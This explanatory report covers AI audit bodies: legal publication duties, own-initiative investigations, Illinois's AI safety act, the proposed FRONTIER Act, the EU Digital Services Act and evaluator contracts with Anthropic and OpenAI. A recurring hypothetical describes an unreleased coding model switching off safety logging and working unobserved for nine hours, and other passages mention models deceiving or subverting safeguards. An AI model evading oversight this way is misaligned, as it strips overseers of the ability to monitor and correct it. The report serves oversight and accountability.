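# Publication duties and self-initiated investigations by bodies that audit AI systems

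## Who audits AI systems, and what the two powers are

In an AI audit, a qualified party examines an AI system, or the company behind it, and checks the findings against a standard such as a law, a technical norm or the company's own safety policy. Many of the ideas behind AI auditing come from financial auditing, aviation certification and bank supervision. Most of the current debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several US laws and bills identify these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

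A small number of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop these AI systems and hold most of the evidence about how safe they are. Everyone else depends on audit bodies, meaning any organisations that get access to check the systems, whether private firms, regulators or ombudsmen. Audit bodies' powers differ a great deal, and two matter most for what the public learns. The first is a publication duty, a legal obligation to make the audit report public. The second is the power to open an investigation without waiting for a complaint or an invitation.

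### What separates an audit from its neighbours

A model evaluation measures some property of a model. Before the release of GPT-5, for example, outside groups tested it for deception, offensive hacking and the ability to work alone for long stretches, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The result of such a test does not by itself show whether the developer met its obligations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluation as one ingredient of an audit. The other is verification, which means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a stated amount of training computation. An audit combines the two in a systematic process and ends with a stated degree of confidence. The paper adds that an auditor of frontier AI needs deep access to information that the company does not publish.

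In a conformity assessment, a body checks a product against legal requirements before it goes on sale. Under the EU's AI Act, each member state has a notifying authority that designates independent assessors to examine high-risk AI systems before they enter the market (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

A regulator can compel cooperation with its inspections. The EU's market surveillance authorities, national regulators that check products already on sale, can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. A private auditor who gets an evasive answer can't compel a better one, but can record the evasion or resign.

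Audits also need standards or specific claims to check against, and for the gravest AI risks much of this is missing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, wants outside groups to investigate first, by forming hypotheses about the risk, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. METR has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is sound regardless. Where standards are thin, an auditor can verify every claim a developer makes and still learn little about the danger. An auditor's freedom to choose what to investigate therefore matters more in AI than in accounting,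 where the standards are old and detailed.

### Auditing a model and auditing a company

Auditing a model means testing it, while auditing a company's practices also means reading its safety policy, interviewing the people who approve releases, finding out who can copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and asking about systems that only staff use.

Brundage and colleagues think the company is the right unit, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. They describe several ways this happens:

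- A developer runs many models at once, and the auditor may examine the best-behaved one while an internal tool with wider permissions escapes attention.
- Engineers change the system around a model, by loosening a filter or connecting a new tool, and last month's result no longer describes the product.
- Safe parts can make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help cause harm as an agent that chains many small steps together.
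- Good security on the public product does little if thieves can take the weights from the training cluster, since they can then run the model without its safeguards.

METR tried the wider approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Pre-release product tests would have missed most of that.

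Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, a full safety audit of a frontier developer covers deliberate misuse (cyberattacks, biological weapons), unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. For each, the auditors examine models and systems, computing hardware and how the company allocates it, and governance. They examine hardware because a large block of computation that the company cannot account for may point to a training run the auditors have not heard about.

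The scheme has four levels of assurance, and auditors need more time and access to reach the higher ones. At the first level, auditors spend a few weeks querying several versions of one system and reading a limited set of internal documents. The second level takes months and adds staff interviews and records of decisions. The third is a multiyear engagement in which auditors have access to the models' internals and "the authority to examine any area of concern". At the fourth, auditors could detect active deception by the company. As of January 2026, the scheme treats the third and fourth levels as not yet feasible and counts METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the first level.

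### Four kinds of audit body

The developer chooses a private auditor, pays it and receives its report. What the auditor sees depends on the contract, or on a statute where one exists. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared auditing in nine industries and argued that auditors selected by the audited company are flexible and quick to find, but have a reason to be lenient because lenient auditors get hired again. Rules on pay only partly fix this. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028, forbids payment that depends on the result but still lets the developer choose a different auditor the following year.

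An **embedded evaluator** is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, at the developer's invitation, with access close to that of its staff. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Funding can come from several sources. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, while OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline. The evaluator reports to the company and, as far as the agreement allows, to the public.

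Governments or legislatures appoint a regulator's leaders, and taxes or levies on the industry fund its work. Its statute determines what information it can see, and it answers to ministers, parliament and the courts. In the EU, the main regulator of general-purpose models is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who are regulators working inside the firms they watch. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean at the University of Wyoming, considers the comparison superficial. Examiners can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers or even close it, while evaluators can only investigate and report. Hill said that if AI companies choose the evaluators, control what they see and may ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks much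 like an internal compliance department. She also conceded that bank supervisors, with all their powers, have failed to prevent major collapses. Her remarks appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report.

A public audit office examines how government spends money and runs its programmes. An ombudsman examines whether public bodies treat people fairly and lawfully. Parliament typically elects or confirms the head of each, approves its budget and receives its reports; the European Parliament, for instance, elects the European Ombudsman. Both can usually see the files of the public bodies in their remit, including files on algorithms those bodies use. Neither normally has a right to enter a private AI company, so their access to frontier developers is limited and comes mostly through government contracts.

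Researchers disagree about whether public bodies or private auditors should assess AI systems. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals, because they consider the information sensitive and the auditor's independence most important there. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, because they think governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, but their point about expertise is still serious. Stein and colleagues partly accept it, estimating that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff.

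### The publication duty

A publication duty is a legal obligation to make an audit report, or a version of it, public by a set time. The obligation may fall on the auditor or the audited company. Most proposals for frontier AI allow redaction, the removal of passages before release.

Permission to publish is weaker than a duty to publish, because the auditor may stay silent and somebody else may control the permission. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025, assessors could publish their research only after the company had approved it in writing. Anthropic's agreement with METR is less restrictive, because the company cannot veto findings and can require only narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) contains an explicit promise that METR will publish its results, but the promise is between two private parties, and a later agreement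 could drop it.

Reporting only to a regulator differs from publishing because the public does not see what officials learn. The Illinois act includes both arrangements. Developers must post a redacted audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but they send a state agency confidential summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models.

### The own-initiative investigation

An own-initiative investigation is one that a body decides to open without a complaint, referral or request from the audited party. A scheduled audit starts on a set date, and a complaint-led case starts when someone such as a customer, employee or rival complains. An incident-triggered review follows an event that a rule or contract has named in advance, such as a serious accident or the release of a new model. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with event-triggered reviews and automated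 monitoring. This combination would catch many problems, but it doesn't include investigations that the auditor chooses to open into issues nobody has raised.

It can be unclear whether an investigation is self-initiated. A regulator that opens a file after reading about an incident in the newspaper acts on its own initiative, because no rule required it to and nobody asked. Deciding to investigate also achieves little without access. METR can choose to study any company's models, but it cannot make a company hand over its logs, as a regulator with statutory powers often can. In July 2026, METR set out how outside researchers could investigate misaligned behaviour after an incident and what access they might need.

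| Audit body | Must its reports become public? | May it open an investigation itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Private auditor | Only where a law requires it | No; contract or statute fixes the scope |
| Embedded evaluator | No legal duty; the agreement may permit or promise publication | In part; it can pursue questions within the access the developer grants |
| Regulator | Varies; many findings stay confidential, as in bank supervision | Usually, within its statute |
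| Public audit office or ombudsman | Usually, through reports to parliament | Usually, but over public bodies |

A hypothetical case shows why each power is weak without the other. Suppose a developer called Larkspur uses an unreleased model to write code. The model switches off part of the logging that safety staff rely on and works unobserved for nine hours. Engineers restore the logs, blame a bad configuration and tell nobody outside the company. Nobody was hurt, so no duty to report an incident applies.

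In the first version of the case, the inspectorate may investigate whatever it likes but may publish nothing. An inspector notices the gap in the logs, asks about it and learns what happened. The inspectorate writes to Larkspur's management, which promises better alarms. If the inspectorate can also impose fines, this may well fix the problem at Larkspur. But other developers with the same set-up do not hear about it, and customers go on trusting the product. Parliament cannot tell how tough the inspectors were. If Larkspur forgets its promise, the only people who could object are obliged to keep quiet.

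Suppose the case goes instead to an audit firm that must publish but may examine only what its contract covers, which is Larkspur's released models and its written safety policy. The auditors work honestly and find both in order. They publish an accurate report online within the month, and readers conclude that Larkspur has its models under control. That is arguably worse than publishing nothing, because the false impression now has an auditor's backing. A body with both powers could have found the nine hours and would have had to report them, though Larkspur might still have asked it to redact the details as trade secrets.

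## Laws that require audit reports to be published

A law could order Larkspur, the imaginary developer with the nine unlogged hours, to publish its audit report and still leave readers with very little. The company might black out the pages that matter, publish a year late, or decide that the fine costs less than the embarrassment. What a publication duty achieves depends on a few drafting choices:

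- which document has to appear (the auditor's report, a summary or both)
- whether the auditor or the audited company publishes it
- how long the publisher has, and what event starts the clock
- who makes the redactions, on what grounds, and whether anyone can overrule them
- whether a regulator receives the full text
- what a breach costs

Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to publish audit reports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the same month, would create two federal publication duties, one for large developers and a more demanding one for very large developers. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the biggest online platforms and search engines rather than AI models as such, and companies have been publishing audit reports under it since late 2024.

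| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | EU Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Redacted report and the company's response to it |
| Deadline after receipt | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Three months |
| Main regulator's copy | Redacted | Full | Full | Full |
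| Official review of redactions | None | No set procedure | On request by certain officials | Regulators receive written reasons |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

In every column the audited company publishes the report and makes the redactions. The auditor has no duty to publish anything.

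### Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Senate Bill 315) on 6 July 2026. It follows similar laws in California and New York, according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The vote was 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and to disclose safety information about new frontier models. Neither law requires an independent audit, but Illinois, which has similar disclosure duties, does. Without an audit, readers depend heavily on the developer's own account, which can lack any outside check. For example, the Illinois rules on model reports require a developer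 to state how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The Illinois General Assembly applied the audit duty to companies that have trained a frontier model and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Such a company must retain an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

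The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the act, which mainly requires it to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from internal use, such as a model getting round oversight. But the developer chooses what to promise on each topic, and the act does not require the auditor to assess whether its danger thresholds are sensible. A company that sets very high thresholds could therefore keep every promise and receive a clean report.

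In the report, the auditor must describe:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommended improvements
- the developer's internal controls, in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them real authority
- who carried out the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the audit firm manages such conflicts
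- the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed

The lead auditor signs to certify the results.

The developer must post a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and to the Attorney General. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company that hires its first auditor late in 2028 could lawfully publish its first report well into 2029.

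The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction in the published version and justify it, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows. It must keep the unredacted report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

The act lets a developer restrict what auditors copy or take away, in order to protect "trade secrets and confidential business information". The redaction clause mentions trade secrets but not confidential business information. On a plain reading, a finding that is commercially awkward but not a trade secret has to stay in the public text unless another ground for redaction applies.

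**The act gives the state no right to the unredacted report.** The agency and the Attorney General can ask the developer for access, but the developer can give them the same redacted version that it publishes on its website. The act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession, along with the auditors' working papers, from freedom-of-information disclosure. Since no clause obliges a developer to hand over an unredacted report, this exemption presumably covers copies that the state gets in other ways, such as a voluntary submission or evidence in a lawsuit.

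Oddly, officials receive the company's own summaries of internal risks in confidence, every three months or on another agreed schedule, but receive the independent auditor's report with passages missing.

Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a much smaller share. An excessively redacted report is arguably not the "compliant document" the act requires, so it could lead to a penalty. But the Attorney General would have to bring that case without having seen the redacted text. Auditors are poorly placed to help, because the developer may bind them to confidentiality and the act provides no channel for them to report to the state. Its whistleblower protections cover employees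 responsible for handling safety risks and do not mention auditors.

The act is stricter about the summary, which the developer may write itself. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable. A developer that described a serious deviation as minor in its summary would risk breaking that rule.

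Developers may also be able to comply by following federal rules. The agency must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that meet certain conditions, and a developer that follows a designated one counts as complying with the Illinois act to that extent. One condition is that the federal rules require independent audits with requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" those in Illinois. The act does not list publication as a separate condition, so if the agency accepted a federal audit whose report stayed private, the public could lose the Illinois report too. The better reading is probably that an audit without publication is not equivalent, but the agency would have to adopt that reading.

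### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would be the main federal regulator of frontier developers.

The yearly audit requirement in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives closely follows the Illinois wording but would cover different companies. It would apply to frontier developers that, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded laboratory with few customers would be covered by the federal rule but not by the Illinois one, which counts only revenue. Auditors would have a right of access to personnel and systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would make it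 harder for a developer to pass the audit by promising little.

The clauses on who gets the full report are poorly coordinated. Developers would send the Under Secretary a redacted copy, and the version available on request would also be redacted. But a separate clause says that whenever a developer redacts a publication, it must send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Together, these clauses would give the Under Secretary both versions of the yearly audit and the Attorney General only the redacted one. This is still an improvement on Illinois, because at least one official could compare the two versions.

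Very large developers, meaning companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. This is a private body, licensed by the Under Secretary, that would report at least every six months. It would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, as well as whether the developer follows them. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is the question the public most wants answered, but competent verifiers could easily disagree on it.

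The procedure would run as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company cannot negotiate over the text before the regulator sees it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within seven more days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
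4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary of the findings together with that opinion, and publishes its own summary and the redacted report.

The publication clause covers only the regular assessment report. The developer's plan and the verifier's opinion of it would go to the government, but the developer would not have to publish either. If a verifier reported a weakness in March, for example, the public might hear nothing about the repair until the next report in September.

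If a verifier concludes that an earlier finding of acceptable risk no longer holds, it must send a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer within seven days. That part of the bill also does not require the developer to publish the report. For up to six months, the latest report on the company's website could contain a favourable conclusion that the verifier had already withdrawn. The bill could have required publication at a later date, since there are good reasons to wait while a dangerous flaw remains unfixed.

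Officials would scrutinize redactions more closely than in Illinois. The public version may leave out information only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, the developer's risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy. The exception for risk-prevention mechanisms looks broad, since those mechanisms are much of what the verifier examines. If the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full text in private. Journalists and researchers would have to persuade one of those officials to request a review.

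Verifiers would also have a reason to report problems. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it assessed turn out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem in a report and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. However, this could encourage verifiers to list every conceivable problem to protect themselves, which would make the reports harder to use.

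State attorneys general could opt in to receive the verifiers' regular and supplemental reports. Under another clause, developers would send them redacted copies, so it is somewhat unclear which version they would get. If the opt-in covers the unredacted reports, the Illinois Attorney General could learn more about a developer under the federal bill than under Illinois's own law.

The penalties would also rise faster than in Illinois, because each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A developer that published 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, while Illinois could seek at most $1 million if its courts treated the delay as one first violation.

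The Under Secretary would also publish a list of the large developers that have filed the disclosure statements the bill requires. Illinois will keep a similar list. Anyone could use the list to find companies with no audit report on their websites. A company that never filed would not appear on the list, though it would face a penalty of $10,000 a day under the federal bill and $1,000 a day in Illinois.

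The bill has not become law, and its text is changing. House leaders referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill. The July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. The outline replaces this ban with a minimum standard, which would let more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who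 had not signed on to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI largely develops its own successors. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

If the audit clauses stayed as they were in July, the change on state law might matter little for publication, because the federal rules are stricter than Illinois's on most points. One exception is the ban on misleading statements. The federal ban covers only knowingly inaccurate statements in the reports that developers publish about new models. The Illinois ban also covers audit summaries and does not require a statement to be knowingly inaccurate, so it might survive as the more protective rule.

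### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each of these companies to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the company complies with the law, including its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. They also check whether it has kept any commitments it made under the law's codes of conduct.

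The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an implementation report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations or justifying why it will not. If the auditor could not examine something, the audit report must explain why.

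Article 42 requires the company to send the audit report and its implementation report to the European Commission and to the national regulator in the country where it is established, without undue delay. It must publish both within three months of receiving the audit report. It may remove confidential information from the public versions, as well as details that could create serious security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. If it does, it must still send the regulators the complete reports, with its reasons for each removal.

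EU regulators hold both the full and the public version of a report, so they can check a redaction without first suspecting that something is wrong. In Illinois, an official has to guess what a redacted passage says. The federal bill is closer to the EU rule because the Under Secretary would also hold both versions. The EU arrangement depends on regulators comparing the two versions, which Article 42 does not require.

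The other advantage of the EU process is that the company's response is published, which neither American text requires. A reader can see that the auditor recommended a measure, that the company refused, and what reason it gave. But the EU process is slower. Three months is a long time for a product that changes every few weeks, and the audit mostly covers the year before.

The EU's penalties are also much larger. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover for breaking the law's rules, or up to $600 million for a company with turnover of $10 billion.

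### One finding under two sets of rules

Suppose Larkspur also runs an AI search engine large enough to be audited under the Digital Services Act. In May 2028 its engineers add a new model to the search engine and let staff use the model widely, without a risk review. In Illinois, skipping the review breaks a promise in Larkspur's framework, while in the EU it breaks the law directly, because a company must assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. Two auditors, one for each law, find that the review was skipped and deliver their reports on 2 October 2028.

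Larkspur has until 1 November to publish the Illinois report. Its summary mentions "one material deviation concerning internal review". In the report itself, Larkspur blacks out the name of the model, the length of the delay and the engineers' explanation. It states that the passage would reveal cybersecurity information, since the model can find flaws in software. The Attorney General asks for the report and receives the same redacted version. The Attorney General can't tell from it whether the justification is honest or covers up an email in which a manager told the team to skip the review.

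In the EU, Larkspur sends the complete report to the Commission and the national regulator soon after 2 October. By 2 November it must adopt its implementation report, in which it agrees to carry out the review and refuses a recommendation to suspend the feature in the meantime. The public versions are due by 2 January 2029, two months after the Illinois version. If Larkspur blacks out the same passage, the Commission can compare the stated reason for the redaction with the email, which it already has.

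Under the Illinois rules, readers learn sooner that something went wrong than they do under the EU rules, but EU readers also learn how the company responded, and a regulator knows what the company removed from the published report. Lawmakers can require both speed and an official check, as the federal bill does by combining a 30-day deadline with a full copy for the Under Secretary.

### What a useful report contains

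An audit report published promptly and with few redactions can still be hard to interpret if it leaves out how the auditors worked. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of background information to accompany evaluations of AI systems. The card covers six things: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, their methods, the access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and how others can review the results. The paper also examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model.

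The Illinois General Assembly's act requires audit reports to name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the audit's methods. The auditor has to judge compliance but does not have to list which models and internal tools it examined and which it left out. A reader of a clean report on Larkspur therefore might not learn whether the auditors looked at the unreleased coding model.

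A bigger weakness is that Illinois doesn't require auditors to disclose limits on their access. An auditor must describe the nature of the information it reviewed, but it doesn't have to say what it requested and failed to get, or whether the developer banned note-taking or allowed only a few days on the premises. Two reports could therefore reach the same conclusion in the same words after very different amounts of work. The federal bill would require verifiers to describe any material limits on their scope or access. Illinois could add the same requirement with almost no burden on developers and without exposing trade secrets.

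The Illinois act also does not specify how much influence the developer may have over the report. An auditor could show the developer a draft, soften a finding after a complaint and sign the final version without mentioning the change. The rule against tying the auditor's pay to the result weakens one motive for this, but the auditor may still want to be rehired, and the developer chooses next year's auditor. Stating in each report who saw the drafts and what changed would help readers judge how independent it is.

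The federal bill provides for more outside review than Illinois does. It would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings. In Illinois, nobody outside the developer and its auditor has a right to see the evidence behind the report, so a reader who doubts a finding has no way to get it checked.

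## What evaluators may publish under contracts with AI companies

No law requires a frontier developer to publish an outside audit until the Illinois duty begins in 2028. An evaluator that wants to publish what it learned inside Anthropic or OpenAI therefore needs the company's agreement, and what it can publish depends on the contract's terms. Most of these contracts are private, but during 2026 reporters, evaluators and the companies disclosed enough of the terms to show how much they vary.

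### Five rights over a report

A developer can hold five kinds of right over an evaluator's report. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Comment: the developer reads a draft and responds, and the evaluator decides what to change.
2. Delay: the developer can hold up publication for a set period, for instance to fix a weakness first.
3. Redaction of listed facts: the developer can remove information in categories that both sides agreed beforehand, such as customer data.
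4. Approval of the text: nothing appears until the developer accepts the wording.
5. Veto: the developer can stop the report from appearing at all.

Suppose an evaluator finds the nine unlogged hours at Larkspur. If Larkspur has a right to comment, it can blame a bad configuration, and the evaluator can print or ignore that explanation. If it has a right to delay, it can postpone publication from January to March. If it can redact listed facts, it may be able to remove the model's name. If it must approve the text, it can refuse until the evaluator either changes "worked unobserved for nine hours" to "experienced a temporary logging fault" or publishes nothing. Approval and veto rights both give the company editorial control, because they let it change or suppress the findings themselves.

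This ranking assumes that each right has firm limits. A right to delay publication with no end date works as a veto. The effect of a redaction right varies even more, depending on what the company may remove. Most of a safety report will remain if the company may remove only customer data and details of a model's architecture, but a company that may remove any non-public information can delete nearly everything an embedded evaluator learned, since evaluators are embedded to see what isn't public. That broader right is close to a right of approval, although the company can only cut the text, not rewrite it.

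To counter these rights, an evaluator can negotiate its own right to tell readers that something is missing. The weakest version lets the evaluator say only that the company removed something. A stronger version lets it describe the kind of information removed and how the removal affects the conclusions. The strongest lets it object publicly. METR (2026) did something like this in March, when it read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and publicly judged the company's redactions against set criteria.

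### Public promises and private negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were privately seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

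The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would carry proprietary information to rivals. The precautions under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

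Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract under which an evaluator can't publish confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies put such clauses in most of their contracts, but an ordinary supplier is not usually the public's main source of evidence about a dangerous product.

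Anthropic's reason for wanting approval over what new firms publish is weak. A new evaluator may well misread an unfamiliar system, but with a right to comment, the company can point out the mistake and the evaluator can correct it. Approval adds only the power to force a change when the evaluator remains unconvinced.

According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one of OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors gives the company time to fix problems before publication. This lets OpenAI delay publication, and how much that restricts an evaluator depends on whether the delay has a fixed end.

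In late September, during these talks, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Reuters noted that it contains no rules on how to conduct the evaluations, which leaves the companies to decide who evaluates them, what the evaluators see and whether anyone else reads the result. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could arguably do by commissioning a review and keeping it private.

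Evaluators published their own minimum conditions the same month, in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. They ask for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. A company can punish an evaluator without breaching their contract by declining to sign another one.

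### The terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's position had begun to soften by 8 October, according to one of Reuters' sources. A week later the company announced its arrangement with METR and described a three-tier system. According to NDTV, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier, which so far contains only METR, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

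METR may explain what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the information itself. METR cannot access the kinds of removable information that UA.News lists, such as customer data, so redacting them would deprive readers of little. The harder cases will involve information METR can access. Anthropic's announcement describes information about training and computing power as commercially sensitive, and an assessment of how fast a company's models are improving can hardly avoid either subject.

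SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic must approve SecureBio's report, and has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. These terms would give SecureBio two reasons to phrase any embarrassing finding gently, though nothing suggests that it will do so.

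### The terms at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a general protocol with disclosure periods before publication, a dispute procedure, and cooling-off periods for assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The detailed terms differ by assessor.

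Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the fullest public account of a contract between an evaluator and an AI company. Transluce will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. Transluce has editorial control over its report and takes no payment. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If OpenAI refuses a request for access, Transluce can report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions.

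A more important clause bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, although it will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use. In Larkspur's case, the model that worked unobserved for nine hours was unreleased, so an evaluator with Transluce's terms could have discovered the episode but not published it. This goes beyond redaction because it removes a whole subject and every conclusion about it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes there. That gives the full text to people above the company's executives, but it is a much weaker check than sending it to a regulator, as the Digital Services Act requires.

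Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own safeguards, and will publish two reports. Under the terms that the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions limit what readers can check. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as an essential part of the deal.

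Apollo's terms are stricter about what it hears from staff. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The rule is sensible in part, because a passing remark may be wrong, but it also gives the company considerable control over the evidence that documents are least likely to contain, such as an engineer's account of why a team skipped a check. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a copy of an NPR story.

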